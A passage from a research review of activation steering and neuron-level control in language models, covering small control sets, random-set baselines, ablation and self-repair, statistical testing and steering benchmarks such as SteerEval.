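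| Intervention | Llama-3.2-3B, answer in prompt | Llama-3.2-3B, new answer | Qwen3-8B, answer in prompt | Qwen3-8B, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Whole direction, at its best layer | 63% | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| 64 values, chosen once, one shared scale | 73% | 66% | 65% | 53% |
| 64 values, adjusted repeatedly | 98% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 3,072 or 4,096 values, adjusted repeatedly | 99% | 90% | 99% | 89% |

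Going from 64 values to several thousand added at most two points. In Qwen3-8B, between 4 and 32 values were often enough. Sets of fewer than 64 values worked much better when they could span several layers, while larger sets also worked within a single layer.

Comparing repeated adjustment with whole directions isn't quite fair, because repeated adjustment used the correct answers directly, while the whole direction was an average that wasn't trained on them. The third row is a better comparison because it uses the answers much less, and it still beats the whole direction in every column. The scores cover only the first token of each answer, so they don't measure the quality of the rest of the text.

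Repeated adjustment helps because the first estimates are unreliable. In an English-to-French task, Ernst and colleagues examined the 16 values with the largest estimated benefit and found that some made the correct answer less likely. The best dose also varied widely between values, and changing two values together had effects that neither had alone. Feng and colleagues also found both helpful and harmful values within one attention head. Changing four helpful values together worked better than changing the best one alone, and adding two harmful values lowered accuracy.

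Longer answers needed larger sets. Ernst and colleagues also made two Gemma-2 models include a given concept in open-ended answers. With 1,024 values they did about as well as recent methods that change the whole stream, but with 64 they matched only the weaker of those methods. Even 64 values worked far better than the ten that had almost no effect on a similar task in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Many of the values weren't specific to the concept. In 256-value sets for 150 concepts, 81 values appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they probably play a general role in producing text.

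Sets for a single prompt can be very small. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the fewest units that keep Gemma-2-2B's next word the same when someone edits the prompt. These units come from a second, more interpretable model that imitates the original. The search adds units in order of their estimated contribution, keeps those that help, and then removes any that prove unnecessary. In a sentiment task, it needed 1.5 units on average and kept the word unchanged for 92% of the edits. Holding the top three units by estimated contribution achieved 46%, and holding the top ten only 31%, which is another sign that individually strong units can interfere with each other. The 92% is partly a result of the stopping rule, because the search continues until it reaches 90%. A set found for one prompt may fail on another.

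### Small sets and whole directions

Like any steering vector, a sparse feature is a single control point that changes the whole residual stream. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results from single features than earlier work had. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags people put on online forum posts, and chose a separate dose for each feature, whereas the earlier work had used the same dose for all of them. On topics from several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but worse than a written prompt. Written prompts also did better on these topics than on the concepts of randomly chosen features, so some of the improvement is probably because the topics were easier.

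They also tried filtering features by their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues recommend, and found only a modest benefit. The two results may be compatible, because matching features to clear, common topics might already remove most of the ineffective ones. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

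Choosing several features raises the same problems as choosing several neurons. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by statistical association isn't the best approach, and that adding features similar to the selected ones improves steering. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features per task. In every combination of model and task, removing the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than removing those chosen by correlation, though a large effect isn't necessarily the intended one.

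For switching language, whole directions have been tested more broadly than single neurons, but the results are not encouraging. In *Perturbation Probing*, pushing along a whole direction changed English output to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, but this worked in only 3 of 19 models. Liu's single-neuron intervention worked in 12 out of 12 cases in one model. Neither result suggests that a control point found in one model will have a counterpart in another.

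Changing fewer values doesn't clearly do less damage either. Three people rated the quality of text from three models on a five-point scale. The text Feng and colleagues produced by changing at most 100 values scored 3.4, 4.3 and 4.3, and the text from the best whole-block method scored 3.3, 4.4 and 4.1. Liu checked that the model still gave fluent, relevant answers with the language neuron changed, and correct products with the arithmetic neuron changed, but didn't test what else either change affected.

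## Testing a proposed control set

A control set can look perfect on the prompts used to find it and work much less well on new ones. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck when writing long lists, for example by naming the same constellation dozens of times. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that would stop these loops. In the smallest model, reversing one neuron's output cut the loops from 13 to 0 in 128 answers. In 96 new answers it cut them only from 6 to 4, because it fixed five loops but caused three others. The model also ended fewer answers on its own, 81 instead of 90. Disabling a set of three neurons in a larger model worked much better, cutting the loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new answers.

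### Fixing the terms in advance

To distinguish cases like these, a researcher can follow five steps:

1. Write down the behaviour, a score for it, the largest acceptable loss of fluency and skill, and the range of doses to try.
2. Choose the neurons and their doses on one group of prompts, then freeze both.
3. Measure the effect and the losses on new prompts, in other contexts and over long answers.
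4. Repeat step 3 with random sets and other comparison interventions.
5. Remove the members one at a time, and look for other sets that work equally well.

For refusal, a researcher might decide before the test to require at least 20 percentage points more refusals of harmful requests, a loss of at most one point on a general-knowledge test, and at most 2% incoherent answers. Without such limits, the researcher can choose how strongly to intervene and which score to use after seeing the results.

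The new prompts should differ from the old ones in more than wording. Four of the six that Lazaridis and colleagues used were rewordings, and the other two never caused loops, with or without the change. Several answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, the average reduction over four models was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0, but the interval for each individual model included zero.

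Testing long answers matters because an effect on the first token may not last. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) makes this point about multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Long answers can also reveal new problems. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the two largest Gemma models write for longer, many loops turned into endless self-correction, which their loop detector often missed.

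Changing the task is an even harder test. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took 36 steering vectors from prompts that invite a particular style and used them for summarising and writing emails, where their effects were significantly weaker.

### Choosing the comparisons

Each comparison tests a different explanation for a good result:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
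|---|---|
| Random sets with the same layers and write strength | Any push of this size at this depth would work |
| Neurons with the strongest connections | A trivial selection rule finds equally good neurons |
| Steering along a whole direction | An ordinary steering vector works as well |
| A written prompt | There is no need to intervene inside the model |

A random comparison set that matches only the number of neurons isn't enough. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes disabling 5,228 of 458,752 neurons chosen for their role in grammar. The next word changed its grammatical category in 41.2% of cases, compared with about 3.6% after disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer. But the chosen neurons may have been more active, and disabling a neuron with a large activation tends to do more damage, whatever the neuron does. For a push, the random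 set should match the dose times the length of the write direction, as it did in Liu's test of the language and arithmetic neurons. The result can depend on which features the random version keeps, as in the dispute over brain networks.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights lowered performance but didn't cause a complete collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random removal had to reach nearly 10% of all neurons before accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks.

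Written prompts are often the hardest baseline to beat. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with methods that intervene inside the model, using three models and simple rules such as answering in lowercase or in one sentence. Prompts succeeded 90–96% of the time and the best internal method 28–39%. No internal method made a model end its answer with "Hope this helps!" The method closest to a small control set, which changes a few selected attention heads, succeeded 0.5–3.2% of the time, about the same as no steering. However, one steering method was slightly better than prompts at getting two of the models to recognise unsafe actions.

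### How surprising is a win over 1,000 random sets?

Suppose someone proposes ten neurons that raise refusals, draws 1,000 matched random sets of ten, and tests all 1,001 sets on the same prompts. The proposed set comes first. If it were just another random draw, each of the 1,001 sets would be equally likely to come first, so

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N} = \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.001,$$

where $N$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is how many of them did at least as well as the proposed one. Every random set needs the same choice of doses as the proposed set, or the comparison favours the set with the better-tuned dose.

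The number of random sets limits how small $p$ can be. Lazaridis and colleagues used five per model, and *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) used five for its matched steering check. With five, $p$ can't fall below $1/6$, even if the proposed set beats every random set.

Now suppose the researcher had tried 50 candidate sets on these prompts and reported only the best. If all 50 were really no better than random draws, the chance that one of them would beat all 1,000 random sets is

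$$\frac{50}{1050} \approx 0.048.$$

That is about one in 21, instead of one in 1,001. The Bonferroni correction multiplies $p$ by the number of attempts and gives almost the same answer, $50/1001 \approx 0.050$.

Testing the best of 50 candidate sets on new prompts removes the luck that came from the first prompts, but not the advantage of having had 50 tries. Even among random sets, the best of 50 may really be better than a typical one. The proposed set could still be useful, but outperforming typical random sets wouldn't show that the selection method is better than trial and error. To test the method, each random set used for comparison should also be the best of 50, chosen on the same prompts as the proposed set.

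*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) shows how many random sets a careful test can need. It compares the neuron set chosen for each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets. By the end of training, removing the chosen set did more damage than removing any of the random sets for eight concepts. All eight results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but only just, because the smallest possible p-value was $1/321 \approx 0.003115$ and the strictest threshold was $0.05/16 = 0.003125$. A few random sets included important neurons and did far more damage than the rest, so counting how many random sets did more damage than the chosen set is safer than measuring how many standard deviations the chosen set is from the random average.

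### Necessary, sufficient and minimal sets

A set is sufficient if intervening on it alone can produce the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour can't occur without it. Steering requires only sufficiency. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two nodes, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is on if either node is on. Removing either node alone doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary, but switching on either one turns on the output. Someone who tested the nodes only by removing them one at a time would wrongly reject both as control points.

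To test whether a set is larger than it needs to be, a researcher can leave out each member in turn and measure the effect again. A member is redundant if the effect stays within a margin fixed beforehand. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes one way to set this margin. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits, or small subnetworks that supposedly perform a task. They added random, presumably useless connections to each circuit and recorded how much changed when they removed one. Removing a real connection should change more than that. The two circuits that programmers had built by hand passed this test, as did two of the four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

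A control set can pass a test that removes one member at a time and still not be the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality, and this test checks only a fairly weak one. Two neurons that cancel each other's side effects can both seem essential, even if removing them together would change nothing. A completely different set might also be smaller.

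Removal can also mislead because deleting one direction from the activations may leave the information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a simple classifier to read a variable from a model's activations, then deleted the direction it used. A new classifier read the variable just as well, with 0.988 accuracy compared with 0.987 before. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear classifier could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task as a result, but less than 3% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions instead.

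### Other sets that work equally well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent what is true. Steering these heads with simple vectors made the model more truthful, and steering random heads mostly didn't. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the change to each set, random sets of 16 often did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as training the whole model. When they optimized one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads matched the fully trained model.

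If the sample is representative, roughly a fifth of the heads could each serve as a single control point. That would make the model easier to control, but it would also make it harder to find where truthfulness is stored. As with minimum driver sets, finding one set that works is weak evidence that its members are special.

Two sets with the same effect on the target can still differ in other ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different connections can be interchangeable, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not. An alternative set therefore needs the same tests as the original, both on new prompts and for side effects.

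Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layers where a model seems to recall a fact are a poor guide to the best layers for editing it. Newer results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares recall and editing layer by layer and finds a correlation of 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. When Lazaridis and colleagues removed layers' outputs in the smallest Gemma model, the results pointed to layers 13–15, but the best changes were in layers 10 and 12.

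Their neuron rankings were also unstable. When they repeated the ranking on other loops from the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 20% in another.

### How claims of control fail

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The text collapses, and the score counts this as success | The score keeps improving at doses where fluency falls |
| The effect depends on the prompt format | The effect weakens when the same task comes in another form |
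| Other behaviours change | Scores outside the target move |
| Other components compensate | Removing the set alone does little, but removing it together with other components does a lot |

The first failure is easy to miss with a simple score. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) detected refusals with a list of phrases such as "I cannot". At the two highest doses, this method's agreement with an independent judge fell to 60% and then 50%, although each figure seems to rest on only about 20 answers. Many of these answers were repetitive nonsense with no refusal phrases, so they would have counted as successes if the goal had been to reduce refusals. More advanced automatic judges can make the same mistake, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). Scoring fluency separately and reading some of the answers both help.

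*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of the second failure. Steering a model's emotions worked at many layers between 8 and 17 when the model wrote freely, but only at layers 16 and 17 when it answered set questions. Testing layer 10 only on free writing would have overestimated its usefulness.

Side effects are common even when the target behavior changes as intended. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal also worsened sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One method that Cai and colleagues tested shortened Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning by 23%, but also reduced its share of correct answers from 50.6% to 33.8%.

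### Compensation after a removal

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups found that when they removed part of a language model, other parts made up for some of the loss. They called this self-repair, and the most systematic study concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

In the standard example, GPT-2-small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that mainly do this. The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in scores, changed by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

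Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main set, then ranking heads by the increase. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a matched control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the main set in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead, backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, so the method was not just responding to damage.

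Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation isn't a response to damage. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false, and found that one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect. They reduced this signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. These components already oppose the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. The same opposition might resist a push that strengthens the signal, but they didn't test this.

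*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both kinds of compensation can occur together. As ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, the backups contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. A removal test should therefore try several amounts of removal and also remove likely backups, because a small effect from one deletion doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

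### SteerEval and finer instructions

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how well ordinary steering vectors do across many behaviours. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces the first, SteerEval, which has 72 concepts and 7,560 examples covering personality, sentiment and language features. Each concept belongs to one of three levels. For personality, a first-level concept might be expressing autonomy, a second-level concept expressing it through self-directed choices, and a third-level concept using the word "self-authored".

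An automatic judge scores each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. This mean is low if any one of them is low, so collapsed text can't score well. The table averages the published scores for Gemma-2-9B over the three subject areas:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
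|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of average activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched prompting at the broadest level but fell far behind on exact wording. Most of the drop came at the last level. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of averages did slightly better at the second level than at the first, scoring 2.83 against 2.68. A fixed vector pushes the same way at every token, which may explain why it can change the tone of an answer but can't place one word in the right spot.

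SteerEval covers single answers and one concept at a time, and it doesn't test small sets of neurons. A proposed control set would need to beat the difference of averages on broad aims, and it would be more impressive if it could also control exact wording.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, produced 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many doses. An automatic judge labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered. Only 11–23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and method, but these figures seem to include doses that were far too weak or too strong. The success rate rose and then fell as the dose increased. The best dose varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Surface features such as emojis were harder to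 steer than tone or persona, which fits the results from SteerEval.

Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the label from the first six tokens of an answer. The classifier compares the model's internal states with and without steering on the same tokens. They scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three labels equally. For vectors made from differences of averages, it reached about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 new ones. It identified 87–93% of oversteered answers but often labelled successful answers as understeered.

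Trying up to 20 doses in the order the classifier recommended found a successful dose about 98% as often as trying every dose, while generating only 11% as many tokens. However, this search picks a separate dose for each prompt and uses the judge to decide when to stop, so a control set with one fixed dose would probably succeed less often.

Simpler predictors give mixed results. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the distance between a behaviour's positive and negative examples barely predicted steering success across 50 behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, agreement between individual pairs of examples correlated with every measure of success. The readability test in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* identified steerable concepts well, with correlations of 0.86–0.91 in five models. These predictors all apply to whole directions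 and might miss single neurons whose effect appears late, such as Liu's arithmetic neuron.
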